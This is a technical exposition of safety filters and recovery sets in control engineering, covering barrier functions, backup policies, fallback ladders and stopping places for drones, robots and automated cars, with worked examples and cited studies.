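*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) includes the requirement about sensors in its definition. The paper covers machines that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. Such networks can fail badly on images unlike the ones they were trained on. In one set of 20 simulated runs, an aircraft taxied down a runway in clear weather until rain began after 20 seconds. The position estimates immediately went wrong, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

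Some measurements survive such a failure, for example those from an inertial sensor. Let $x$ be the state, $g(x)$ the measurements that survive, and $w$ a disturbance from a known, bounded set $\mathcal W$. The function $f$ gives the next state. A set $\mathcal X_R$ of acceptable states is a *recovery set* under the policy $\pi_R$ if

$$f\big(x,\pi_R(g(x)),w\big)\in\mathcal X_R\qquad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal X_R\text{ and all }w\in\mathcal W .$$

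From anywhere in the set, one step of the policy ends inside the set, whatever the disturbance. The same is then true of the next step and of every later one. The policy acts on $g(x)$ instead of $x$, so it has to choose the same action in any two states that the surviving sensors cannot tell apart. A recovery set is therefore a safe region whose policy does not use the failed perception system. (The similarly named recoverable set is larger.)

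In their first test, Sinha and colleagues applied the definition to a simulated drone that had to land by camera. If the camera failed during the descent, the remaining sensors measured the drone's tilt and velocity but not its position. The drone could then no longer land accurately, so they placed the recovery set in the open air. From a high enough altitude, the drone kept itself level, applied slightly more thrust than it needed to hover, and climbed away. A comparison controller that assumed the camera would always work crashed the drone when the camera failed 1.5 seconds into the run.

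In the second test the drone had to stay inside a box in the air, which ruled out climbing away. Hovering was also unsafe, because wind could make the drone drift by about a third of a metre per second, and without a position measurement it could not avoid the edges of the box. The recovery set was now the ground, apart from a strip representing a road, and the policy was to apply no thrust. The drone and its sensors were the same as in the first test, but the safe regions changed because the acceptable states did.

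Even when the drone had landed, its position estimate could be off by 5 centimetres in normal operation, so a drone standing 2 centimetres outside the road strip might appear to be inside it. The safe set was invariant for the true state but not for the estimated state, which the planner used. Sinha and colleagues therefore also started the fallback whenever the planner could find no valid plan.

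The system must also detect a fault for a recovery set to be of any use. Its monitor, calibrated on recorded faults, raises an alarm when the camera becomes unreliable. To limit the chance of missing a fault to 5%, the monitor needs more than 19 recorded faults. With 19 or fewer, it can meet that limit only by sounding the alarm constantly. The guarantee weakens if conditions in use differ from those in the recordings.

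### How long a hovering drone is safe

The open-air region satisfies the definition because the drone's model doesn't include a battery. Suppose a real drone can hover for 20 minutes on a full charge, and the designer adds the remaining charge to the state. Charge drops at every step in the air, and the drone crashes when it runs out, so no set of airborne states is control-invariant any more. If landing takes two minutes, a fully charged drone can hover for 18 minutes before it has to start landing. Hovering states with enough charge to land are still in the recoverable set, but the only safe region is the ground.

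The difference may not matter for a short job. Sinha and colleagues require the drone to stay safe only up to a time limit, and a 20-minute hover is long enough for a ten-minute flight, but not if the drone has to wait for a person who may take an hour to arrive.

### Certifying a region with a Lyapunov function

A drone on the ground with its rotors off is easy to check because nothing moves. If the system keeps moving within a region, we need a proof that it never leaves. The usual tool is a *Lyapunov function*, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves under its policy. The states where the function is at most some level $c$ form an invariant set, because the system could leave only if the function rose.

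Take a hovering drone that can measure its position and has to stay near one point along a line. Let $x$ be its distance from the point in metres and $v$ its velocity in metres per second. The policy sets the acceleration to $u=-x-v$, which pulls the drone back towards the point and damps its motion. A suitable Lyapunov function is

$$V=x^2+xv+v^2,$$

and its rate of change is

$$\dot V=(2x+v)\,v+(x+2v)\,u=-(x^2+xv+v^2)=-V .$$

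$V$ therefore falls by about 63% every second. For any $c$, the states with $V\le c$ fill an ellipse that the drone never leaves.

The designer wants the largest ellipse that contains only acceptable states. Suppose there are walls 2 metres away on either side. The ellipse for level $c$ extends $\sqrt{4c/3}$ metres, so the walls allow $c=3$. The largest acceleration the policy commands anywhere in the ellipse is also $\sqrt{4c/3}$, or 2 metres per second squared when $c=3$. If the motors can supply only 1, the drone gets less acceleration in the outer part of the ellipse than the formula for $\dot V$ assumes. The calculation is wrong there, so the designer has to reduce $c$ to 0.75.

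| Largest acceleration available (m/s²) | Largest level $c$ | Reach on either side | Area compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 m | 100% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 m | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.5 m | 6.25% |

Wind sets a lower limit on the region's size. If gusts can add up to 0.25 metres per second squared in either direction, then $\dot V\le-V+0.5\sqrt V$, which is negative only when $V$ is above 0.25. A gust could push the drone out of a smaller ellipse. With motors that supply 1 metre per second squared, any level from 0.25 to 0.75 works. If a fault halves the motors' strength, the upper limit drops to 0.1875, which is below the lower limit of 0.25, so this policy and function no longer certify any region. If the designer expects the drone to need the region after a motor fault, the designer has to calculate the limits for the weakened motors.

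The method can leave out states that are safe. In still air, with 1 metre per second squared of acceleration available, a drone passing the point at 1.5 metres per second has $V=2.25$, far outside the certified ellipse. But if it braked fully, it would stop after 1.125 metres, well short of the wall, and could then fly back. Its state belongs to the recoverable set, so the growth algorithm would add it. A small certified region can therefore have a large recoverable set around it.

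Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, start from a region of this kind for the sideways motion of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They approximate the motion near hovering with linear equations, choose the feedback by a standard method, and take an ellipse around the hovering state. A computer then searches for a larger set and a controller that brings the quadrotor from there into the ellipse within one second. The controller must respect the limits on thrust and roll angle throughout the larger set and keep the quadrotor inside it on the way, so the larger set is also a safe region. The search works only with polynomial equations or polynomial approximations, and it may not find the largest possible set.

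Another of their examples has no resting point. An object moves along a line with a wall at position 0, and its region consists of the positions $x$ and velocities $v$ for which

$$h=-x-2-\tfrac12(v+1)^2\ge0 .$$

The policy is to accelerate away from the wall forever at the full rate of 1. $h$ then increases at 1 per second, so the object never leaves the region. Its speed grows without limit, but the proof is correct because the wall is the only hazard in the example. For a real vehicle, the designer would have to add a speed limit and any hazards in the other direction to the definition of acceptable states, and the region would no longer qualify.

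### Regions that stay safe with no action

If its controller stops working, a landed drone stays safe, but one hovering in place falls. A region is *passive* if the system stays in it when the agent does nothing, and *actively maintained* if the agent has to keep acting. A system can be moving and still be in a passive region. The spacecraft that Hobbs and colleagues describe circles its target with its engines off, so its closed orbits are passive.

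In the ten-state example, H, A and B are passive. If the designer named {f, g} as a fourth safe region, the rover would have to keep driving the whole time it was there, so it would depend on its motor.

In research on environmental management, Heitzig, Kittel, Donges and Molkenthin's *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (2016) distinguishes regions by what a system does by itself and what it can do under management. In a *shelter*, the system remains in desirable states without management. From a *glade*, managers can bring the system to a shelter without it leaving desirable states. In a *lake*, they can keep the system in desirable states by managing it forever, but can bring it to a shelter only by passing through undesirable ones. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses algorithms from viability theory to sort states into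 these classes.

The relaxed rule does not let an agent in a lake leave for the shelter, because the way there passes through undesirable states. If the managed part of the lake counts as a safe region, the agent may stay there for good, but this is sensible only if its control is very reliable. If control has a one in a thousand chance of failing each hour, the chance that it lasts a year is about one in 6,400, and a short spell in undesirable states on the way to a shelter may be the smaller risk. The time allowance from the crisis-time calculation would let a designer permit such a passage.

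Passive regions matter most for an agent that people may switch off. Switching off an agent in an actively maintained region causes the failure that the region was meant to prevent, so its operators cannot safely use the switch. The design requirements depend on how much warning the agent gets. A drone that gets two minutes' notice needs only to be able to land in a passive region within that time. With no notice, doing nothing has to be an adequate recovery policy from every state the agent enters. A drone in flight cannot meet that condition, but a slow ground robot can if it has spring-applied brakes that engage when the power fails. Such brakes make many states safe that would otherwise need continued control, because they change what happens when the agent does nothing.

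### Where an automated car may stop

A car on a motorway cannot just switch off where it is. SAE J3016 (2021), the engineering society SAE's vocabulary for driving automation, uses *minimal risk condition* to mean a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This requirement is weaker than control invariance because the car need not be able to stay in that state indefinitely without a collision.

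*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. Its term for the recovery policy is *minimum risk manoeuvre*, an automatic procedure for minimising risks in traffic. The system carries it out if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, or if the system or the car has a severe failure. Severe failures of the car include loss of the power supply, brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure, so the manoeuvre may have to work without some of its usual equipment. A *target stop area* is a place where the car might stop, such as an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the area beside the road, the slowest lane of traffic or the car's own lane.

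The last of these can be a poor safe region. A stopped car stays where it is without any control, but the state also includes the traffic behind it. At 130 km/h, the top speed the regulation permits for these systems, a following driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 167 metres to stop. If a bend hides the car until the driver is 100 metres away, and the driver cannot swerve, the two collide at about 93 km/h, and the stopped car can do nothing to prevent it. At 60 km/h, the system's limit in the original text, the same driver needs only about 44 metres.

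Even so, the car's own lane is often the easiest place to reach. Reaching the other places takes more driving, which the car has to do with whatever still works after the fault.

| Stopping place | What the car needs in order to get there | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lane | Brakes and enough steering to follow the lane | Traffic from behind |
| Hard shoulder | A gap in the traffic, and sensors that can find it | Traffic passing close by, or an obstacle on the shoulder |
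| Parking space off the motorway | Several more minutes of working sensors, steering and power | A second fault on the way |

The regulation gives systems that can change lanes a separate mark on their approval. A system that cannot change lanes cannot reach the hard shoulder by itself. The responsible UN forum has since adopted an amendment that limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

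The United Nations adopted newer rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Drafts from the preceding months use the term *mitigated risk condition*. One May 2026 amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table.

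GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the new rules. According to that guidance, the rules specify when a car must enter this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The parking brake holds the car still passively in every case, but the car's exposure to other traffic varies greatly.

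Mandatory reports may not reveal how often cars stop in bad places either. In April 2026 SAE proposed revising the list of events that manufacturers must report, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises its reasoning. The draft rules required a report when a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe location, which the rules did not define. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a success. GlobalAutoRegs notes that UN delegates amended the fallback requirements again before adopting the approval rules as Regulation 185.

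### Ordered fallbacks

Designers often rank the possible stopping places from most to least desirable, and the vehicle goes to the first one it can still reach safely. A fault tends to rule out the better places first, because reaching them takes more driving and more equipment. The last place on the list has to be reachable from every state in which the vehicle normally operates. Otherwise, the vehicle might be unable to reach any place on the list.

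A *fallback ladder* can also consist of actions. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe one for robots that choose among several candidate movements. A fixed check on the robot's geometry and limits removes every movement that might break a constraint. If no candidate is left, the robot works through four steps in order:

1. It makes a safe stop, using a braking manoeuvre that the designers have verified beforehand for every state in its operating range.
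2. It reverses along its recent path to the last state in which it had an allowed movement.
3. It searches again, with more candidates and a shorter planning horizon.
4. It asks a person to take over by remote control.

The first step alone makes the robot safe, provided that its model of itself and its surroundings is conservative enough. An unexpected load or a blind spot in its sensors would break that assumption. The other three steps get the robot working again. This sequence therefore suits a robot that can nearly always stop without causing harm, such as an arm at a workbench, but not a drone over a lake or a car in the fast lane, for which the first stop might be the most dangerous step.

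A ladder can also hide poor performance, since a robot that stops every few seconds will rarely collide with anything. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that developers should report how often the robot falls back, as well as how often it collides.

They fixed the order of their ladder in advance. Regulation 157 partly sets the order by law, and its order is nearly the reverse of theirs. Unless there is a severe failure, the system first prompts the driver to take over, and begins the minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. The driver can also override the system at any time. A person in the driving seat can take over within seconds, while a remote operator may take minutes, so it makes sense for the robot to stop before requesting help.

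For fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer largely decides which regions are safe enough to stop in. At a UN session in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and show that their automated driving systems pose no unreasonable risk.

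A safety case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with learned components. Developers who use them are asked to list the possible reasons for doubting each claim, called *defeaters*, and to answer them. Typical defeaters are that the case leaves out a hazard or that the tests covered too few situations. A manufacturer that ranked the hard shoulder above the car's own lane would have to answer the objection that the shoulder may be blocked, or that changing lanes to reach it may be riskier than stopping at once. Because the rules don't rank stopping places, a regulator who disagreed with the ranking would have to dispute the manufacturer's argument.

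## Enforcing the rule while the agent works

Even when a designer knows which states are recoverable, a *safety filter* has to check each action before the agent takes it. The agent's ordinary, or *nominal*, controller proposes an action. The filter passes it on if it is safe and otherwise changes it as little as safety requires. The nominal controller can be an unverified neural network, because the filter provides the safety guarantee.

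### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ of the state that is nonnegative exactly on the set the agent must stay in. Suppose the state changes according to $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action and $U$ is the set of actions the motors can deliver. The rate of change of $h$ is then $\dot h(x,u)=\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)$. The function qualifies if, at every state with $h(x)\ge0$, some action in $U$ satisfies

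$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all at zero. With $\alpha(h)=h$, for example, $h$ can fall no faster than $e^{-t}$, so it never becomes negative.

At each moment the filter takes the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$ and solves

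$$\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

This is a *quadratic program* because the objective is a square and the constraints are linear in $u$. A computer can solve a small one in about half a millisecond.

For the car approaching a wall, a suitable function is $h=d-v^2/2$, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If the driver brakes at rate $u$, then $\dot h=-v(1-u)$, so with $\alpha(h)=h$ the filter requires $v(1-u)\le h$. A car travelling at speed 4 needs a distance of 8 to stop. At a distance of 12, the filter lets the driver coast. At 10, it applies at least half the maximum braking, and at 8 it brakes fully. With $\alpha(h)=4h$, it would not intervene until the distance fell to 9, and would then brake more sharply.

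The distance $d$ would not work as a barrier function by itself, for two reasons that *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) gives using an equivalent example. The rate of change of $d$ is $-v$, which does not depend on the brakes, so the program has nothing to adjust. The states with $d\ge0$ are also not control-invariant, because a car that is still moving when it reaches the wall will hit it. Some designers avoid this problem by assuming that the motors can supply unlimited force, which may be harmless at low speed but not for a fast machine.

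### Simulating the recovery policy

Few machines have a formula as simple as $v^2/2$. A *backup control barrier function* uses a simulation instead. From the current state, the filter simulates the recovery policy $\pi$ for a time $T$. It accepts the state if the simulated path passes only through acceptable states and ends in the safe region $K$. Let $\varphi(\tau,x)$ be the simulated state after time $\tau$. As before, $\ell$ is nonnegative on the acceptable states and $k$ is nonnegative in $K$. The barrier function is

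$$h(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T}\ell\big(\varphi(\tau,x)\big),\ \ k\big(\varphi(T,x)\big)\Big\},$$

the smallest margin anywhere on the path, including the margin inside $K$ at the end.

The states with $h\ge0$ form a control-invariant set as long as $\pi$ keeps the system in $K$ after reaching it. From any of these states, $\pi$ reaches $K$ by time $T$. Every state along the path also belongs to the set, because the rest of the path still reaches $K$ in time. The set is therefore a certified part of the recoverable set, limited to states from which $\pi$ succeeds within $T$.

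The agent may take any action that keeps $h$ from falling too fast, even if it departs from $\pi$. The filter enforces this at many sampled points along the simulated path by limiting how quickly the present action may reduce the margin at each point. Chen and colleagues prove that some action always satisfies all of these constraints. The recovery action does, because taking it now leaves the predicted path unchanged, so no predicted margin before the end shrinks, and at the end $\pi$ keeps the system in $K$.

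The backup method needs more computation while the agent is working. For a car model with three variables, Chen and colleagues needed 37 seconds to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation beforehand and then 0.5 milliseconds per decision. The backup method needed no preparation but took about 5 milliseconds per decision. For a quadrotor model with 16 variables, far too many to solve the equation on a grid, it took about 33 milliseconds.

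The path could briefly enter an unacceptable state between two sampled points. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) rules this out by requiring a margin of at least $\tfrac12 T_s L_\varphi L_\ell$ at every sample. $T_s$ is the time between samples, $L_\varphi$ is the greatest speed at which the state changes under the recovery policy, and $L_\ell$ is the most that $\ell$ can change per unit of distance. If $\ell$ is the distance to a hazard, the robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, the required margin is 10 centimetres.

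The simulation is only as accurate as its model. In a two-aircraft example, Chen and colleagues had to assume that the other aircraft would hold its heading, and they say the method works poorly against an adversary.

### When to switch to the recovery policy

Two related filters use the same simulation but either keep the nominal action or replace it entirely. *Model predictive shielding* simulates the nominal controller for one control step, followed by the recovery policy. If the simulated path is acceptable and ends in the safe region, the agent takes the nominal action. Otherwise it follows the recovery policy. The second filter, *gatekeeper*, tries many times for switching from nominal control to the recovery policy and picks the latest one from which recovery still works.

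*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods in simulation. In one test, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The robot was safe in a side pocket or at the goal. The figures are averages over five trials.

| Filter | Path it simulates | Share of time under nominal control | Reached the goal |
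|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | Recovery policy from now on | 28.8% | No |
| Model predictive shielding | Nominal controller for 0.1 s, then recovery policy | 55.3% | No |
| gatekeeper | Nominal controller for up to 10 s, then recovery policy | 87.5% | Yes |

The robot had two safe regions, the pocket and the goal, but the recovery policy drove it to the pocket unless it was already at the goal. With the other two filters, the robot therefore retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. The gatekeeper filter can also accept a path on which the nominal controller drives the robot to the goal and the recovery policy only has to keep it there.

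Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the nominal action unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, as long as gatekeeper's search includes a switch after one step. The same holds for backup barrier functions, except possibly at the edge of the set where they are inactive. If gatekeeper searches only a short way ahead or tries few switching times, it behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

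gatekeeper's extra freedom has a consequence for an agent that people may recall without warning. Its certified plan can include several more seconds of nominal control, during which an immediate switch to the recovery policy might fail. If the recall also disconnects the nominal controller, perhaps because someone suspects a fault in it, the agent may be unable to carry out the plan. A backup barrier function avoids this problem because it certifies that the recovery policy works from the present state.

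### Storing certified states along the way

The simulation time $T$ limits which states the filter can accept. A car that brakes at one unit of deceleration needs 4 units of time to stop from speed 4. If being at rest is the safe region and $T=3$, the filter rejects that speed even when the wall is a hundred units away. Increasing $T$ would help, but it would make every decision take longer.

A newer method, from *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026), lets the simulation stop before it reaches the safe region. The filter stores *balls* along recovery paths it has already certified. A ball contains all states within a given distance of its centre. The recovery policy takes every state in a ball into the next ball after a set time, and the last ball in a chain lies inside the safe region or an older ball. If recovery takes 12 seconds and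 $T$ is 5, the filter can simulate 5 seconds, find that the path ends in a stored ball, and rely on the chain for the remaining 7.

Each ball must also be large enough, given its distance from the previous one, for the two to overlap sufficiently. Otherwise the system could pass through uncertified states on its way to the next ball, even if it arrived on time. Uzun and Daş prove that, under these conditions, the recovery policy keeps the system within the union of the balls and the safe region, and brings it to the safe region from every ball in finite time. The procedure resembles the growth algorithm in that each new ball qualifies by leading to something certified earlier.

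The filter adds balls where the agent is likely to need them. Every $T$ seconds, it predicts where the nominal controller will take the agent, looks for states from which the simulation would end outside the certified region, and tries to build a chain from those states. It accepts a chain only after checking that it meets all the conditions.

Uzun and Daş tested the method on a simulated quadrotor descending into a slot one metre wide. The recovery policy was to climb back to a hover at 12 metres, and the goal was at height 0. With $T=5$ seconds, the standard filter stopped the descent at 8.64 metres. With 7.5 seconds it stopped the descent at 5.04 metres, and with 10 seconds the quadrotor reached the goal. With the new filter, the quadrotor reached the goal with $T=5$. The new filter added three sets of chains, which reduced the lowest safe resting height from 8.64 metres to 5.33, then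 2.36, then −0.49.

By the end, the filter had stored 6,229 balls. They added at most 0.5 milliseconds to each decision, while the shorter simulation saved about 1.3 milliseconds. The search for new chains took further computation, so the saving was modest in this example. Uzun and Daş have not yet found a limit on how many balls the filter may need. All the chains depend on the same policy, model and final region. If that region became unusable, every certificate that relied on it would fail at once, which is a reason to have several final regions.

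### Why a union of safe regions is safe

With several regions, the filter has to keep the agent in their union. A union of control-invariant sets is control-invariant because any state in the union lies in some $K_i$, and the actions that keep the system in $K_i$ forever also keep it in the union.

The intersection of two control-invariant sets, however, is not always control-invariant. Suppose a rover at $p$ must drive to either $q$ or $r$, and can stay at either. The sets $\{p,q\}$ and $\{p,r\}$ are both control-invariant, but their intersection is $\{p\}$, which the rover has to leave.

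In the proof, the agent stays in the region where it started. A filter built that way would be safe, but the agent could never move to another region, and moving between regions is much of what the relaxed rule is meant to allow. A useful filter has to let the agent leave $K_1$ as long as it is already in $K_2$ when it leaves.

### Why all the constraints together are too strict

Giving the quadratic program a separate barrier constraint for each of two regions is too strict, because the agent only needs to be in one of them. Each constraint keeps its own function nonnegative, so together they keep the agent in the intersection of the regions.

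Take an agent on a line that chooses its velocity directly, so that $\dot x=u$ with $u$ between −1 and 1. It can stand still, so every interval is control-invariant. Let the regions be $K_1=[-1.8,\,0.2]$ and $K_2=[-0.2,\,1.8]$, with barrier functions

$$h_1=1-(x+0.8)^2,\qquad h_2=1-(x-0.8)^2 .$$

When both constraints are enforced, an agent that starts in the overlap can use only the positions from −0.2 to 0.2, a width of 0.4. With either region alone it could use a width of 2.0, so adding a second safe region in this way removes most of the positions available to it. The union of the two regions runs from −1.8 to 1.8, a width of 3.6.

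The two constraints also interfere with an agent outside the overlap. At $x=1$ the agent is safe, well inside $K_2$, but $h_1=-2.24$. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the constraint for $K_1$ forces it to move left at a speed of at least 0.62.

A state is in the union when at least one of the functions is nonnegative, that is, when $h_{\max}(x)=\max_i h_i(x)\ge0$. But $h_{\max}$ has a kink wherever two of the functions tie for the maximum. In the example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ tie at $x=0$, where their slopes are −1.6 and 1.6. Since $h_{\max}$ has no single slope there, the usual barrier condition is undefined.

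### Three ways to handle the kink

*Nonsmooth* methods keep the exact maximum and use a set of slopes at the kink. This set, the *generalised gradient*, contains the slopes of all the tied functions and everything between them, and the filter requires the barrier condition to hold for every slope in the set. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the approach to functions built from any nesting of minima and maxima. Recovery to several regions produces such nesting because each backup barrier function is a minimum along a path and the union takes the maximum over regions.

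The resulting action can jump. If the agent in the example wants to move right at speed 1, the constraint for $K_1$ gradually slows it to 0.225 as it approaches $x=0$. Just beyond that point, only the constraint for $K_2$ applies, and the permitted speed jumps back to 1. Real motors may not be able to change speed that abruptly.

A *soft maximum* rounds off the kink. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, use

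$$h(x)=\frac1\kappa\ln\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\kappa h_i(x)}\Big)-\frac b\kappa .$$

With a larger $\kappa$, this function follows the true maximum more closely. Without the buffer $b$, it is up to $\ln m/\kappa$ larger than the maximum, so it can count states outside the union as safe. Setting $b=\ln m$ prevents this error but makes the set smaller. In the example, with $\kappa=2$, the agent can still use positions from about −1.6 to 1.6, and it crosses the overlap smoothly, with its speed never dropping below about 0.8.

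Molnar and Ames tried the method on a robot avoiding a rectangular obstacle. The safe set is a union of four regions, since the robot must be left of the rectangle, right of it, above it or below it. The full buffer for four regions would have been $\ln4$, but only two of them meet at each corner, so $\ln2$ was enough and wasted less space. When they let $\kappa$ grow without limit, the robot's velocity command jumped at the corner, as it does with the exact maximum.

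*Combinatorial* barrier functions avoid both the smoothing error and the jump. Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, keep one constraint per region but loosen it for regions that are not currently the best:

$$\dot h_j(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\Big(h_{\max}(x)+\big|h_j(x)-h_{\max}(x)\big|\Big)\qquad\text{for every }j .$$

For the region with the largest $h_j$, this is the ordinary barrier condition. For the others, the absolute value gives more slack the further their $h_j$ is below the largest. At $x=1$ in the example, the constraint for $K_1$ becomes $u\le1.16$, which has no effect. The agent still slows to 0.225 at the tie, but its permitted speed then rises gradually as it moves into $K_2$. With a steeper $\alpha$, such as $\alpha(h)=5h$, the agent in this example can cross at full speed.

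| Method in the interval example | Positions the agent can use | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Both constraints at once | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One region alone | −1.8 to 0.2, or −0.2 to 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Soft maximum with $\kappa=2$ and full buffer | about −1.6 to 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Exact maximum, nonsmooth or combinatorial | −1.8 to 1.8 | 3.6 |

The combinatorial method can also require the agent to stay in at least $r$ of the sets, by using the $r$-th largest function in place of the maximum. If each set contains the states that can reach one region, $r=2$ would keep two regions within reach in case one is lost. The set of states that meet this stricter requirement need not be control-invariant, for the same reason that an intersection need not be. Even for a plain union, Ong and colleagues leave open when a single action can satisfy all the constraints at once.

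### SafeSpace

Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, address that problem by letting the filter choose how much to loosen the constraints. The quadratic program now picks the action $u$ together with an auxiliary variable $\omega\ge0$:

$$\min_{u\in U,\ \omega\ge0}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2+c\,\omega^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_j(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h_j(x)\big)-\omega\,\rho\big(h_j(x)-h_{\max}(x)\big)\ \text{ for every }j .$$

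The function $\rho$ is zero at zero and positive everywhere else. For a region that ties for the maximum, the last term vanishes, leaving the ordinary barrier condition. For any other region, a large enough $\omega$ keeps the constraint from restricting the controller. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) uses the same variable in filters for agents that must reach a target while avoiding hazards, so the controller can ignore noncritical constraints.

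The weight $c$ has to be positive, but the filter's interference is close to minimal only if the designer keeps $c$ small. Suppose $\rho(s)=|s|$ and $\alpha(h)=h$, and the agent in the example is at $x=1$ and wants to move right at speed 1. $K_2$ permits this, but switching off the constraint for $K_1$ takes an $\omega$ of about 1.8, which adds to the objective the filter minimizes. With $c=0.01$, the filter slows the agent only to 0.98. With $c=1$, it slows the agent to 0.09, although nothing dangerous is near.

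The method also needs a *compatibility condition*. At every state in the union, a single action must satisfy the ordinary barrier conditions of all the regions that contain the state. The action need not satisfy the conditions of the other regions, since $\omega$ can handle them. In the interval example, standing still satisfies both conditions throughout the overlap. Under the compatibility condition, Ong and colleagues prove that the program always has a solution, that the action changes continuously with the state, and that the agent never leaves the union. They add that considering only the regions that tie for the maximum would be enough.

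Even the weaker condition can fail. Suppose a car drives at constant speed towards a post and can only steer. Let $K_1$ contain the states from which it can still pass on the left, and $K_2$ those from which it can still pass on the right. At the last possible moment, a car slightly left of centre must steer fully left, and a car slightly right of centre must steer fully right. A car exactly in the centre could do either, but no action satisfies both conditions, and no continuous controller can keep the car safe on both sides of the centre line. The union is still control-invariant, as the proof above shows, but the car needs a rule for choosing a side and keeping to it.

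### Regions with a gap between them

If we move the two regions apart, to $[-2.2,\,-0.2]$ and $[0.2,\,2.2]$, their union is still control-invariant but has a gap 0.4 wide. The agent moves continuously, so it must leave the union to get from one region to the other. Any filter that confines it to the union therefore prevents it from crossing, however the filter handles the kink.

If the states in the gap are acceptable, simulating the recovery policies solves the problem. If each region's policy drives towards it at full speed and then stops, and $T=0.5$, the agent can travel up to 0.5 during the simulation. It can therefore reach the left region from anywhere up to $x=0.3$, and the right region from anywhere beyond $x=-0.3$. These two enlarged sets overlap by 0.6 and cover the whole gap. The agent may leave the left region because it can still return, and it is already in the right region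 by the time it no longer can. A simulation time of 0.1 would be too short, as it would leave a gap of 0.2 between the two sets.

If the gap is a canal in which the agent would sink, the simulation correctly rejects every state in it for any $T$. Two shortcuts can get this wrong. With barrier functions centred on −1.2 and 1.2, a soft maximum with $\kappa=1$ and no buffer is positive throughout the gap, so it would certify the canal as safe.

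The other risk arises in discrete time, where a filter compares the state before a step with the state after it. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) points out that the maximum then needs no nonsmooth analysis, because the filter doesn't calculate a slope. But an agent that covers 0.5 in one step could start in one region and end in the other. Both states would pass the filter's check even though the canal lies between them, so the filter must also check the path within the step.

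### Several recovery policies at once

The filter combines the methods by simulating each recovery policy separately and accepting a state if at least one policy succeeds. It cannot merge the regions first and then simulate the merged controller because, as Ong and colleagues explain, the constraints require a differentiable recovery policy, and the merged controller may not be differentiable.

Rabiee and Hoagg compared one recovery policy with three on a pendulum that has a weak motor and must stay within about half a turn of upright. They released it at rest 2.7 radians from upright, most of the way to the limit. With one policy, which aims for the upright position, the pendulum left the acceptable states, and a longer simulation would not have enlarged the certified set. With two more policies, aimed at a quarter turn to either side, it stayed within the limit. They cut the simulation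 time for each policy from 15 seconds to 5, so the total computation was about the same.

Rabiee and Hoagg's filter blends the recovery actions when it has little margin left. Blending can be dangerous, since the average of steering left and steering right around a post is driving straight into it. The filter therefore follows a single recovery policy once the margin falls below a threshold, and changes policies only at that threshold. The action can jump at the threshold if more than one policy is available.

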